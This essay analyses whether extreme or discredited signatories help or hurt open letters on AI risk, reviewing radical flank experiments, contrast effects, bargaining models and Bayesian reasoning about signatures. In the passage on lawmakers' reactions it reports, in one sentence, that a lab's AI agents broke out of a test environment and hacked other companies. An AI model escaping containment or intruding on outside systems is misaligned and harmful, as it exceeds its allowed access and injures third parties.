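# Do extreme or discredited allies help or hurt open letters on AI risk?

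## AI risk letters and the question of who signs them

An open letter on AI risk is a public text, with a list of signatories, that warns of danger from advanced artificial intelligence. Most also ask companies or governments for something, such as a pause in development, a ban or new rules. Some organisers call theirs a statement, a declaration or a petition. Much of the letters' influence comes from their signatories, who since 2023 have been an odd mix, including Nobel laureates, the heads of leading AI companies, a teachers' union, evangelical leaders, protest groups, Elon Musk, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former aide to Donald Trump.

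Organisers often deliberately recruit a mix of respected and divisive signatories. It is less clear whether this helps. A famous or divisive name may bring a letter to people who would never have read it, but it may also persuade others that worrying about AI is for cranks or for the other political party. Groups that never sign anything together can still affect one another, since the public may judge a research institute partly by the protesters outside an AI company's office.

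### Five letters

- March 2023, the pause letter: in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signatories including Musk asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- May 2023, the extinction statement: in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
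- October 2025, the superintelligence statement: in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, signatories from Prince Harry to Bannon called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it.
- March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026): unions, religious groups, family-policy conservatives and progressive campaigners endorsed 33 principles for keeping humans in charge of AI.
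- July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier": more than 1,200 AI company employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The organisers built these lists in different ways. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, let any member of the public sign the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. Its counters have shown 31,810 and 134,015 signatures respectively. "Pacing the Frontier" was more restrictive, and all 1,134 of its first-day signatories worked at companies building frontier models (the most capable systems of the day), according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

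Even when anyone can sign a letter, organisers choose which names to advertise. The press release for the superintelligence statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck in the line under the headline, ahead of five Nobel laureates. The placement was surely deliberate. The Future of Life Institute later used its newsletter to promote the pairing of Bannon with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and asked readers who would have predicted it.

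### What a letter is for

The letters have a poor record of getting their requests met. No lab paused in 2023. But Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who then led the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said many people were already anxious about AI but kept quiet "out of fear of being branded Luddite scaremongers", and he wanted to make the subject respectable enough to discuss.

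The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gave a similar reason for its extinction statement two months later. It said people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Suppose half the researchers in a laboratory worry about where their work is going, but each believes the others don't. They all stay silent, which reinforces the mistake. Each could learn from a public list that the others worry too, and that the others now know this as well, whereas only the surveyor would learn of the worry from a private survey. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, and said it corrected the belief that only a handful of people in AI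 were "doomers".

Struckman and Kupiec at MIT wrote to 143 early signatories of the pause letter for *Why They're Worried* (2023), received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed in serious hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and some thought the letter would help a cautious company justify going slower. The sample is small and self-selected, so the proportions are weak evidence about signatories as a whole, but the interviews show that people can sign a letter without agreeing with much of its text.

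This matters for the question of allies because readers usually see only a few signatories' names and none of their reservations. Struckman and Kupiec observed that hundreds of experts had given the pause letter its credibility, but only the opinions of a few public figures, such as Musk and Tegmark, had reached the wider public. Similarly, Semafor's short news item *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) named three signatories (Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon) and left out the Nobel laureates.

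So a letter's different purposes call for different signatories. A reporter wants a name that readers recognise, even a scandalous one. An engineer who worries about whether it is safe to speak wants to see people her manager respects. If she sees mostly people her manager laughs at, the letter may confirm the fear that Tegmark hoped to remove.

### A radical neighbour and a disliked co-signatory

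Most of the research that bears on these letters is about radical flanks rather than open letters. A radical flank is a group in a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of the movement's moderates. A positive radical flank effect is a rise in support for the moderates caused by the radicals' presence, and a negative one is a fall. The sociologist Herbert Haines made the first systematic study of the subject. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines "radical" and "moderate" by whether outside audiences, rather than the group itself, see the group's aims, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate.

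*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) gives clear examples of the other terms. Each participant in its experiment received descriptions of two climate groups. One, Global Warming Warning, was always described as lobbying governments, sponsoring petitions and holding peaceful demonstrations. The description of the other, Climate Action Today, came in several versions.

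A group's agenda is what it demands, and its tactics are what it does to get it. In the moderate-agenda version, Climate Action Today wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, while in the radical-agenda version it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. In the moderate-tactics version, it held marches and teach-ins, while in the radical-tactics version it damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. A group can be radical in its agenda and moderate in its tactics, or the reverse. Open letters are among the mildest tactics, so AI letters differ from one another almost entirely in agenda.

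Contrast occurs when people judge the moderates as milder because they compare them with the radicals. A participant who has read about the stone-throwing may find Global Warming Warning's petitions sensible. Assimilation, commonly called guilt by association, occurs when people judge the moderates as more extreme or less trustworthy because they group them with the radicals. A participant might conclude from the stone-throwing that climate activists are dangerous, and trust the petitioners less too.

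Now compare two cases from AI. In one, protesters blockade an AI company's office while a separate institute lobbies for safety tests. The institute has its own name, its own proposals and its own spokespeople, who can criticise the blockade in public if they like. Here one can ask what a radical flank does to a separate moderate group. In the other case, Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put their names under the same sentence about superintelligence. Here one has to ask what a disliked co-signatory does to a shared text. (A co-signatory is simply a person or organisation whose name stands under the same text as others.)

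Findings about radical flanks may not apply to joint letters, because contrast requires two separate things to compare and a reader of the superintelligence statement has only one text. Bannon and Bengio signed the same statement, so she can't reject his version and accept Bengio's. Simpson and colleagues expected that a positive flank effect would shrink, and might reverse, if opponents could convince the public that radicals and moderates were one group or close allies. People who sign a letter together give opponents evidence for that claim.

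A disliked signatory does not necessarily harm a letter. Respected signatories may improve its reputation as easily as disreputable ones damage it, and a reader who distrusts Bannon may be impressed that Bengio and Rice were willing to sign alongside him. Results about separate groups do not settle whether a disliked signatory helps or hurts.

The same group can be both a co-signatory and a radical flank. The protest group Pause AI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside the American Federation of Teachers, but it may act as a radical flank to the union when it holds its own demonstrations. One letter can also be a radical flank to another. In July 2026, AI company employees requested tools that might one day permit a slowdown, which looks very moderate beside a call to prohibit superintelligence.

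### Extreme allies and discredited allies

People who complain about a letter's signatories often conflate extreme allies with discredited ones. An extreme ally is one whose demands or tactics go well beyond those of the other signatories. A group that wants to end all AI research permanently would be an extreme ally if it signed a letter supporting safety testing. A discredited ally is one whom a given audience distrusts or dislikes, whatever the ally demands. Bannon is a discredited ally in the eyes of many Democrats, though he made the same demand as Rice when he signed the superintelligence statement. An ally can also be extreme without being discredited, since a much-admired scientist might hold the most drastic view on the list.

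An ally is extreme relative to the other allies but discredited only with a particular audience, and audiences disagree. Musk is the best-documented case. The Dispatch's *Elon Musk Favorability Over Time By Party* (2025) reports that in April 2022, 63% of Republicans viewed him favourably and 11% unfavourably. Democrats were split, with 31% favourable and 37% unfavourable, but a month later those figures were 24% and 51%. By the summer of 2025, YouGov found, fewer than 10% of Democrats had a favourable view of him, while he remained popular with Republicans. AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025) found that 57% of the whole public viewed him unfavourably that June. In the polling average in Silver Bulletin's *How popular is Elon Musk?*, his net rating was −18.6 in March 2026, down from −7.9 a year before.

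These pollsters used different samples, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but its direction is clear. A signature stays on a letter even if the signatory's reputation changes, which is awkward for organisers. Democrats who open the pause letter today see a signatory who is less popular with them than at the time of signing.

Averages can also hide the party split. If a signatory's name raises support for a letter by five points among Republicans and lowers it by five among Democrats, a survey of the whole public may find no effect. That result would mislead organisers who need votes from both parties in a legislature, or who badly need one party in particular.

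Readers are divided by their views of AI companies as well as by party. In the release launching the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human declaration, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, attacked "Silicon Valley’s reckless race-to-replace humans". Readers who agree with Aguirre may well distrust "Pacing the Frontier" because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, while a machine-learning engineer may consider Amodei's signature the best reason to read it.

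### What "help" and "hurt" could mean

A claim that a particular ally hurt a letter is unclear without a specific outcome. Studies in this area measure at least five: press attention, public support for a group, public support for a policy, the actions of lawmakers, and the willingness of other people to sign.

Publicity and popular support can move in opposite directions. According to *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property are good at winning publicity, but in three experiments they lowered popular support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Robb Willer, Matthew Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff call this the activist's dilemma. They found the same drop in identification in six experiments, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

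People can apparently also dislike a group without turning against its policy, at least over the length of a survey. When Simpson and colleagues described one group as using radical tactics, participants' support for that group fell and their support for the moderate group rose, but their support for climate policy did not drop.

Many organisers care most about what lawmakers do, but that is the hardest effect to trace to a letter. Tegmark pointed to the Senate hearings that followed the pause letter. In September 2026, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the labs, in a joint statement on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), to coordinate in order to "pace the frontier of AI development". That phrase is nearly the title of a letter that AI company employees had published five weeks earlier. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows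 for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that, a week before that letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The lawmakers also wrote of alarming behaviour and a "warning shot". The letter may have influenced their wording, their decision to issue the statement, or neither.

Willingness to sign gets the least attention, although every open letter depends on it. The extinction statement went first to a few eminent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and Roose reports that it then went to the major labs, where employees signed it. Early signatories attract later ones, and presumably they can also put them off. The pause letter, which Musk signed, drew few signatures from the leading labs. His involvement may have deterred people there, but so may the letter's demand, which would have required them to stop their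 own work. The list of signatories doesn't show why others stayed off it, because those who read the letter and declined left no record of their reasons.

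## Theories of how an extreme or disliked ally changes a message

An ally can change a letter's effect without changing anyone's opinion of its text. A minister may make a deal with the scientists because she dreads dealing with the protesters, or a voter may hear of the letter only because a prince signed it. But much of the argument over allies is about how people judge a message by who supports it, and psychologists have a fairly precise theory of that.

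### Contrast and assimilation

Bless and Schwarz (2010) argue in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects* that to evaluate anything, people need a mental picture of it and of a standard to compare it with. People form both pictures on the spot from whatever comes to mind. If a scoundrel comes to mind and people include him in their picture of the thing they are judging, it looks worse (assimilation). If they exclude him, he may lower the standard instead, making the thing look better by comparison (contrast).

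Someone who has just thought of Richard Nixon, for example, will rate politicians in general as less trustworthy, because Nixon was one. But she will rate Newt Gingrich as more trustworthy than she otherwise would, because Gingrich is a different person and almost anyone looks honest compared with Nixon.

Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, tested how thinking about a scandal affects trust in politicians, using 32 students in Mannheim who had no party preference. Half of them first had to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German political scandal. On a scale from 1 to 11, these students rated the trustworthiness of politicians in general at 3.4, against 5.0 among students who had not been asked about the scandal. But they rated three well-known politicians who had no part in the affair at 5.6, against 4.9. Each figure comes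 from only eight students, and the gain for the three politicians just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scandal's effect on ratings of politicians in general also reversed when students rated the three individuals first, with those who had recalled the scandal giving 5.5, against 4.1 in the comparison group.

Applied to a blockade of an AI company's office instead of a scandal, the theory implies that people who have just read about the blockade will think worse of AI safety campaigners as a class and better of a particular institute that took no part. Both effects can happen at once, so a study that measures only one will miss the other.

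The institute gains only under some conditions, though. Bless and Schwarz expected a scandal involving one politician to hurt others who were unknown, because people have to judge an unfamiliar politician by their view of politicians in general. Most voters don't know most AI policy institutes, so an extreme ally might hurt them in the same way. Bless and Schwarz also thought the benefit could disappear if people already disliked a politician, or found him similar enough to the one in the scandal to conclude that he was dishonest too.

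Readers can't separate a co-signatory from the letter he has signed, so the theory implies assimilation, in which their opinion of him, good or bad, carries over to the letter. Assimilation also happens with people whose connection to a group is ambiguous. *Context effects in political judgement* tested this in experiments with 146 and 32 German students, using Richard von Weizsäcker, a respected German president who had spent decades in party politics but whose office stood above it. As Bless and Schwarz recount, students who had to name his party then rated it more highly than students who had to name the office that set him apart from it. Similarly, people rated the Republicans lower after being asked which party Colin Powell had declined to run for than after being asked which party he had joined. A scientist who shares a letter's worries but announces that she won't sign it may lower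 readers' opinion of the letter in roughly the same way.

The length of the list should matter too. In *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, Bless, Igou and colleagues found that an untrustworthy politician had less effect, in both directions, when participants also had other politicians in mind. One discredited signatory among a hundred respected ones should therefore do little damage, provided that readers think of the other names. Bannon should matter more to someone who learned of the superintelligence statement from a news item that named only him and two other signatories.

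Another condition is the strength of the radicals. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on the Israeli settlement movement, argues that weak radical flanks make a movement's centre look moderate, while strong ones damage the whole movement's credibility. It finds that weak flanks helped the settlers expand between 1967 and 1983 and again after 1997, whereas a strong flank in the early and middle 1990s damaged their reputation and lost them votes. The evidence comes from one movement over three periods, and many other things changed between them. But the claim fits the psychology, since a radical group that dominates the news is harder to think of as separate from the movement.

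### The same effect in reverse

People usually discuss contrast as a benefit to moderates, but it can also harm whoever is asking for the most. In the blog post *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen suggests that you can push a position out of the Overton window by inventing a new moderate position that makes the existing one look radical. The Overton window is the range of positions that people can hold in public without being dismissed as fringe.

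The post illustrates this with explorers in a cave where stones have begun to fall. At first, some want to go deeper for treasure and others want to leave at once. Then a third group proposes wearing helmets and descending more slowly, and complains about "cave doomers". This makes leaving the extreme position, although the people who want to leave haven't changed their minds. When a large rock falls, the explorers might have turned back, but the moderates use it to persuade the reckless to put on helmets.

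A reader who first sees the request from AI company employees for tools that could slow development may find a ban on superintelligence more outlandish than she otherwise would. On this view, the organisers of the ban letter should worry more about respectable engineers with a more moderate request than about protesters who are more radical than they are.

Lermen offers an analogy and no data, and the analogy depends on the roof actually collapsing. If it isn't, the people proposing helmets have helped the group. If it is, the moderates do harm only if the group might otherwise have left. If the reckless members were never going to turn back, helmets still make the group safer. The effect also requires people to see the two demands as rivals. If advocates of a ban welcome the slowdown tools as a first step, readers have less reason to dismiss the ban as the unreasonable extreme.

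### Bargaining

Radicals can help moderates even if the public's opinion of the moderates doesn't change. Suppose a radical campaign will cost a company money, and a moderate group offers a deal that would spare the company some or all of the trouble. The company will agree to more reforms to get that deal than it would have without the campaign. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) trace an early version of the idea to Jo Freeman, who argued in 1975 that lesbian and socialist feminists had raised the bargaining power of mainstream reform organisations in the US women's movement.

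Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, turn this into a formal model. Two firms compete to work with a cooperative activist, who can choose only one of them. A confrontational activist then attacks the other. Each firm bids by offering reforms. In the simplest version, in which the activists have no favourite, each firm offers

*x* = *r* + *h*,

where *r* is what the partnership is worth to the firm in itself and *h* is the harm that the campaign would do. The reasoning is that of an auction: the winner gains *r* and escapes *h*, so it is willing to bid up to the sum of the two. If the partnership is worth 10 and the campaign would cost 40, the firm offers 50. If the threatened harm doubles, it offers 90, and the cooperative activist has done nothing to earn the extra 40.

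Baron and colleagues also ran an online experiment, meant to calibrate the model rather than test it. In 837 usable responses, participants played the firms and the activists in a dispute over internet privacy. The firms' offers rose with the threatened harm. About two thirds of the people playing the cooperative activist chose to give money to the confrontational one's campaign, which suggests that many of them understood where their bargaining power came from. They report that participants' perceptions and attitudes had little effect on the bidding or the funding. That shows bargaining can work without contrast, but the game stated the threats in dollars and paid people according to their results, so perceptions had little chance to affect what they did.

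Outside the laboratory, bargaining requires radicals who can do real harm, moderates who can offer some relief from it, and an official who is free to make concessions. Grandy and Hiatt studied opposition to US hydroelectric power facilities from 1987 to 2019 and found that a radical flank hurt the businesses when regulators had wide discretion and had the opposite effect when they had little.

This reasoning applies more readily to a separate protest group than to a name on a letter. A signature by itself does no harm to an AI company. Lawmakers might take Bannon's name as a sign that his followers would turn on them for siding with the industry, but the threat would then come from his followers rather than from the signature.

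### Gupta's game

In a 2002 paper on nationalist movements, the political scientist Devashree Gupta used a game to model whether moderates should keep their distance from radicals. Moderates move first and decide whether to distinguish themselves clearly from the radicals. The outside actors the movement is pressing, such as a government, then decide whether to make concessions. If the outside actors refuse, the result depends on whether they are strong enough to suppress the movement.

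| Moderates' move | Outside actors' reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish themselves | Concede | Moderates gain, radicals lose |
| Distinguish themselves | Refuse, and are strong | Both lose |
| Distinguish themselves | Refuse, and are weak | Radicals gain, moderates lose |
| Do not distinguish themselves | Concede | Both gain |
| Do not distinguish themselves | Refuse, and are strong | Both lose |
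| Do not distinguish themselves | Refuse, and are weak | Both gain |

The top row shows the positive radical flank effect, in which the government makes concessions to the moderates alone. The third row shows the negative effect, in which the moderates have split from the radicals and gained nothing by it, and the movement has continued without them.

In the table, moderates never do better by distancing themselves if the government's reply stays the same. They do equally well if the government concedes, equally badly if a strong government refuses, and worse if a weak one refuses. Distancing therefore helps only if it changes the reply. It may well do so, since a government that would never reward a movement containing stone-throwers might gladly sign an agreement with people who have denounced them. The case for distancing is best against a strong government, whose refusal would ruin everyone.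 Against a weak one, moderates who break away may lose control of the movement to their rivals.

*Are You One of Those Women?* (2021) concludes that conflict among women's organisations in Texas fuelled a radical flank effect and helped the activists reach important goals. The organisations fought one another as well as their opponents during a campaign for an equal legal rights amendment that ran from the late 1950s to the early 1970s.

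People who sign a letter together give up the first move. Bengio can freely criticise Bannon's other opinions, but he can't offer the government a milder version of a sentence they have both signed. If the government grants the request, it grants it to everyone on the list, including people it would hate to give a victory. Only the lower half of Gupta's table then applies. The advantage is that opponents will find it harder to split the signatories by satisfying a few of them with small concessions. Signatories can still withdraw or publish their reservations, but readers seldom hear about it.

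Gupta's game is also limited as a model of open letters. Its radicals and moderates are separate groups, and the government can tell them apart. A disliked celebrity who signs a moderate letter is not a radical, at least in agenda. The government may still refuse because it dislikes him, but the game doesn't include that motive.

### Attention

The simplest argument for a notorious ally is that he gets a letter into the news. Suppose a letter with only respectable signatories reaches 100,000 people and wins over 10% of them, a gain of 10,000 supporters. With a notorious name on it, the letter reaches a million people, wins over 3% and puts off 1%. It is now far less persuasive per reader, yet it has gained 20,000 supporters. (These figures are invented, and if the name puts off 3%, the gain is zero.)

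A notorious signatory can help a letter by attracting coverage only if the coverage mentions what the letter asks for as well as who signed it. The letter must also be short of attention, because a name can't introduce an idea to people who have already heard it. That condition was easier to meet in early 2023 than it is now. Finally, the people the name puts off must not be the ones whose support the organisers need most. A senator's staff will probably read a letter from prominent scientists whether or not a prince has signed it, so for them the notorious name is a drawback with no benefit.

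### A signature as evidence

Readers can also treat a signature as evidence about whether a letter is right, meaning that the danger is real and the proposed policy would reduce it. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a letter is right, so she starts with a probability of 0.5. Then she sees that a scientist has signed it. She thinks this scientist would sign with probability 0.6 if the letter were right and 0.2 if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 3. Her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75.

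Suppose a campaigner signs nearly every letter of this kind, with probability 0.9 whether the letter is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a reader learns nothing from the signature. Lohmann's (1993) *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* builds a theory of protest on the same idea. In the model, some extremists protest regardless of what they privately know, in order to sway the political leader. A rational leader therefore discounts the extremists in the crowd and changes policy only if she estimates that enough moderates turned out.

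An unlikely signer's name can be stronger evidence than the scientist's. Suppose an executive's company would lose money from the policy, and the reader thinks he would sign with probability 0.10 if the letter were right and 0.02 if it were wrong. He probably won't sign in either case, but he is five times as likely to sign if the letter is right, so his signature alone would raise her probability that it is right from 0.5 to 0.83.

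A signature can also count against a letter. Suppose a Democrat puts the probability that the letter is right at 0.75 after seeing the scientist's name, then notices that a Republican strategist also signed. She suspects he likes policies that help his party a good deal but do nothing about the danger. She puts his chance of signing at 0.2 if the letter is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. The ratio is one half, so her odds fall from 3:1 to 1.5:1 and her probability drops to 0.6. A Republican may read the same name quite differently, because these estimates reflect the reader's opinion of the signer.

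By this calculation, an extreme ally who would sign whether or not the letter was right has a ratio of about 1, so his signature neither helps nor hurts. A discredited ally does damage only if his support makes the reader think the letter more likely to be wrong. Dislike alone isn't enough, since a reader may loathe Bannon and still reason that he would be unlikely to sign alongside Susan Rice unless the concern was serious.

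Missing names are also evidence. Suppose a scientist would sign with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. A reader who expected to see her name and doesn't find it should lower their probability that the danger is real from 0.5 to 0.33. So an ally who frightens off one good scientist may hurt the letter more through her absence than through his own signature. The harm is smaller if the reader knows why she stayed away, since her refusal to sign alongside him is only weak evidence about the danger.

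Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that people's decisions to sign are independent of one another, given whether the letter is right. Under that assumption, two scientists with a ratio of 3 each would raise the reader's probability that the letter is right from 0.5 to 0.9. But if the second scientist signs whatever the first signs, the second signature adds no evidence, and the probability should rise only to 0.75. Organisers create this kind of dependence when they recruit through friends or show early names to later invitees.

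Selective recruitment weakens the evidence from unlikely names even more, because an unlikely alliance is less surprising when the organisers went looking for one. Suppose an organiser approaches 50 people, each as unlikely to sign as the executive, and advertises whoever accepts. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is over 99% if the letter is right and about 64% if it is wrong. A reader who knows only that somebody accepted should raise the probability that the letter is right from 0.5 to about 0.61, well short of 0.83.

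### What the theories predict

These accounts disagree in places, and evidence could tell them apart:

- If contrast works as Bless and Schwarz describe, a radical group should raise support for a separate, well-known moderate group and lower trust in the movement as a whole. Obscure moderates should lose.
- The moderates' gain should shrink or reverse when people see moderates and radicals as one group. Public distancing should protect it.
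- Bargaining implies that concessions to moderates rise with the harm radicals can do, even where opinion of the moderates stays flat. Contrast without bargaining implies the opposite pattern, with better opinions and no concessions.
- If attention is what matters, a notorious name should increase coverage most for letters that would otherwise get little, and it may do so while making each reader less likely to agree.
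- A disliked signatory should do more harm on a short list, or in a news story that names only a few people, than on a long list that people actually read.
- Unexpected signers should persuade more than predictable ones, and a partisan's name should move the two parties in different directions.
- A signer who backs every such letter should make no difference if readers reason in the Bayesian way. If they form an average impression of the names instead, a disliked one should drag the letter down even when his signature carries no information.
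- If Lermen is right, people who first read a milder letter should support a stricter one less.

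## Survey experiments on radical flanks

To test for contrast, researchers can tell some people about a radical group and others about a milder one, then give everyone the same description of a moderate group and ask them about it. Simpson and colleagues ran two such experiments, with 2,772 participants in total. The climate groups used earlier as examples of tactics and agenda come from the second experiment.

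### Two experiments with invented groups

The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. Participants first read about one group and answered questions on it. The group with a moderate agenda, Americans Against Animal Cruelty, wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating. The group with a radical agenda, No Animals for Food, wanted people to stop using animal products altogether. For each agenda, some participants read that the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic and doused streets and meat trucks with the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals, and that some of its activists advocated violence against farmers.

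Each participant saw one of the four combinations, chosen at random. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, whose members sang, chanted and gave speeches outside factory farms. The climate experiment, with 1,656 people, had the same structure. The averages below show support for the moderate group.

| What the first group was like | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
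|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate groups. Across both agendas, support for the moderate climate group was 69.31 among people who had read about marches and 73.15 among those who had read about stone-throwing. In the animal-rights study, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25. Reading about stone-throwing also made people more willing to attend the moderate climate group's events or sign its petitions (48.88 to 53.13), and they rated its tactics as less radical, even though its description was identical in both conditions.

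A radical agenda had no such effect. In the climate study, it did not significantly change any judgement of the moderate group. In the animal-rights study, people identified with the moderates somewhat more after reading about No Animals for Food but didn't support them significantly more.

Wider attitudes didn't change either, and not only on climate policy. People who had read about the blood and entrails were as likely as the others to say they would cut down on meat. The moderate group became more popular, but support for its cause stayed the same. This result is more useful to an organisation that wants members than to the organisers of a letter that asks for a law.

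### How large the effect is

A rise of 3.84 points on a 100-point scale is hard to judge without knowing how much people's ratings vary anyway. The usual remedy is to divide by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, which was about 27.8 points in the climate study:

3.84 / 27.8 ≈ 0.14.

The animal-rights study gives the same figure (0.24 / 1.70), which is a small effect. If you randomly picked one person who had read about the stone-throwing and one who had read about the marches, the first would rate the moderates higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the stone-throwing made no difference.

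Small effects need large studies. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of *n* people each. The difference between their averages, in standard deviations, has a standard error of √(2/*n*). To count as statistically significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting there, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives

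*n* = 2 × (2.8 / *d*)²,

where *d* is the true effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.14 the answer is 800 people per group. For an effect of 0.50 it is only 63.

Simpson and colleagues had about 830 people on each side of the tactics comparison in the climate study, which is just enough. They had about 560 in the animal-rights study. Most other researchers in this area have had far fewer.

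### Conditions that favoured contrast

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which encourages them to compare the two. With a longer gap, they might have remembered only that animal-rights people throw entrails, and thought less of the next animal-rights group they came across.

Nobody in the experiments tried to link the two groups, either. In politics the opponents of a movement do this constantly, and often successfully.

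The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Simpson and colleagues propose that the moderates' tactics look milder next to the radicals', so people identify with the moderates more and therefore support them more. The ratings fit this explanation, but the researchers randomly assigned only the first group's tactics and agenda. They measured identification without manipulating it, so people may equally have decided that they supported the moderates and then reported feeling close to them.

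The climate study also found slight evidence of assimilation, or guilt by association, though other effects outweighed it. People who had read about stone-throwing thought that others would approve of the moderates more. Once Simpson and colleagues controlled for this, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

Bless and Schwarz expected unknown moderates to suffer, but the moderate groups here gained even though the researchers had invented them and no participant could have heard of them. The most likely reason is that each participant had just read a full description of the group, so they didn't need to rely on their view of campaigners in general. By contrast, few voters will read a paragraph about an AI policy institute before forming a view of it.

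The experiments show that a moderate group does better beside radicals than beside other moderates, but not how it would do alone, because every participant read about two groups.

### Attempts to find the effect again

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two similar experiments, reported in *The Radical Flank*, without knowing of Simpson and colleagues' results. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a main group and a smaller one. Both groups were peaceful in one version and violent in another. In the third, only the smaller group was violent.

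The British study surveyed 485 people about student protests against a university's decision to serve less green food at catered events. The violent group harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group was 4.12 on a seven-point scale when it appeared beside the violent group and 3.36 when it appeared beside another peaceful group. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times the effect Simpson and colleagues found.

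The American study, with 455 people, was about fracking in a Utah county, and the violent group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. This time the moderates' gain was 0.16 and not significant. Dasch and colleagues suspected that the study was too small, and the formula supports this. With about 150 people in each version, either study had less than a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. The American result is almost exactly what we would expect from Simpson and colleagues' figure, so the two don't conflict even though the American result was not significant.

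The British result needs explaining. A study of that size can't return a significant effect smaller than about 0.22, so if the true effect is 0.14, any significant finding will exaggerate it. But chance alone doesn't easily explain an estimate as high as 0.50. Perhaps violence against bystanders produces a stronger contrast than damage to company property. Or perhaps the groups' history mattered, as Dasch and colleagues suggest. The American article mentioned that the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. Readers may find it harder to see moderates as different if they once belonged to the same organisation as the rioters.

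Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found an effect of 0.03. Kane chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.50, and it was large enough for that. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.32 to 0.38, so the result is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.50 but provides almost no evidence for or against an effect of 0.14. Kane's sample also included fewer women and far fewer conservatives than the British one.

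A much larger experiment in France is a more serious challenge. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 people, some of whom read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. There was no evidence that the extreme protests raised support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided people equally between the four protests and a control condition, each group had about 1,600 people, and they would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.14.

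| Experiment | People in each compared group | Moderates' gain (standard deviations) | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | about 560 | 0.14 | 65% |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | about 830 | 0.14 | 81% |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK | 154 and 165 | 0.50 | 24% |
| Dasch and colleagues, US | 149 and 156 | 0.16 | 23% |
| Kane | about 64 | 0.03 | 12% |
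| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | about 1,600, if equal | none found | 98% |

Nationality alone poorly explains the French result, given that the British moderates gained so much. The French participants' existing views of climate protesters may have mattered more, since highway blockades and attacks on museums had been in the news across Europe. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) make the related point that experiments with unfamiliar groups capture first reactions, which may change with repeated exposure.

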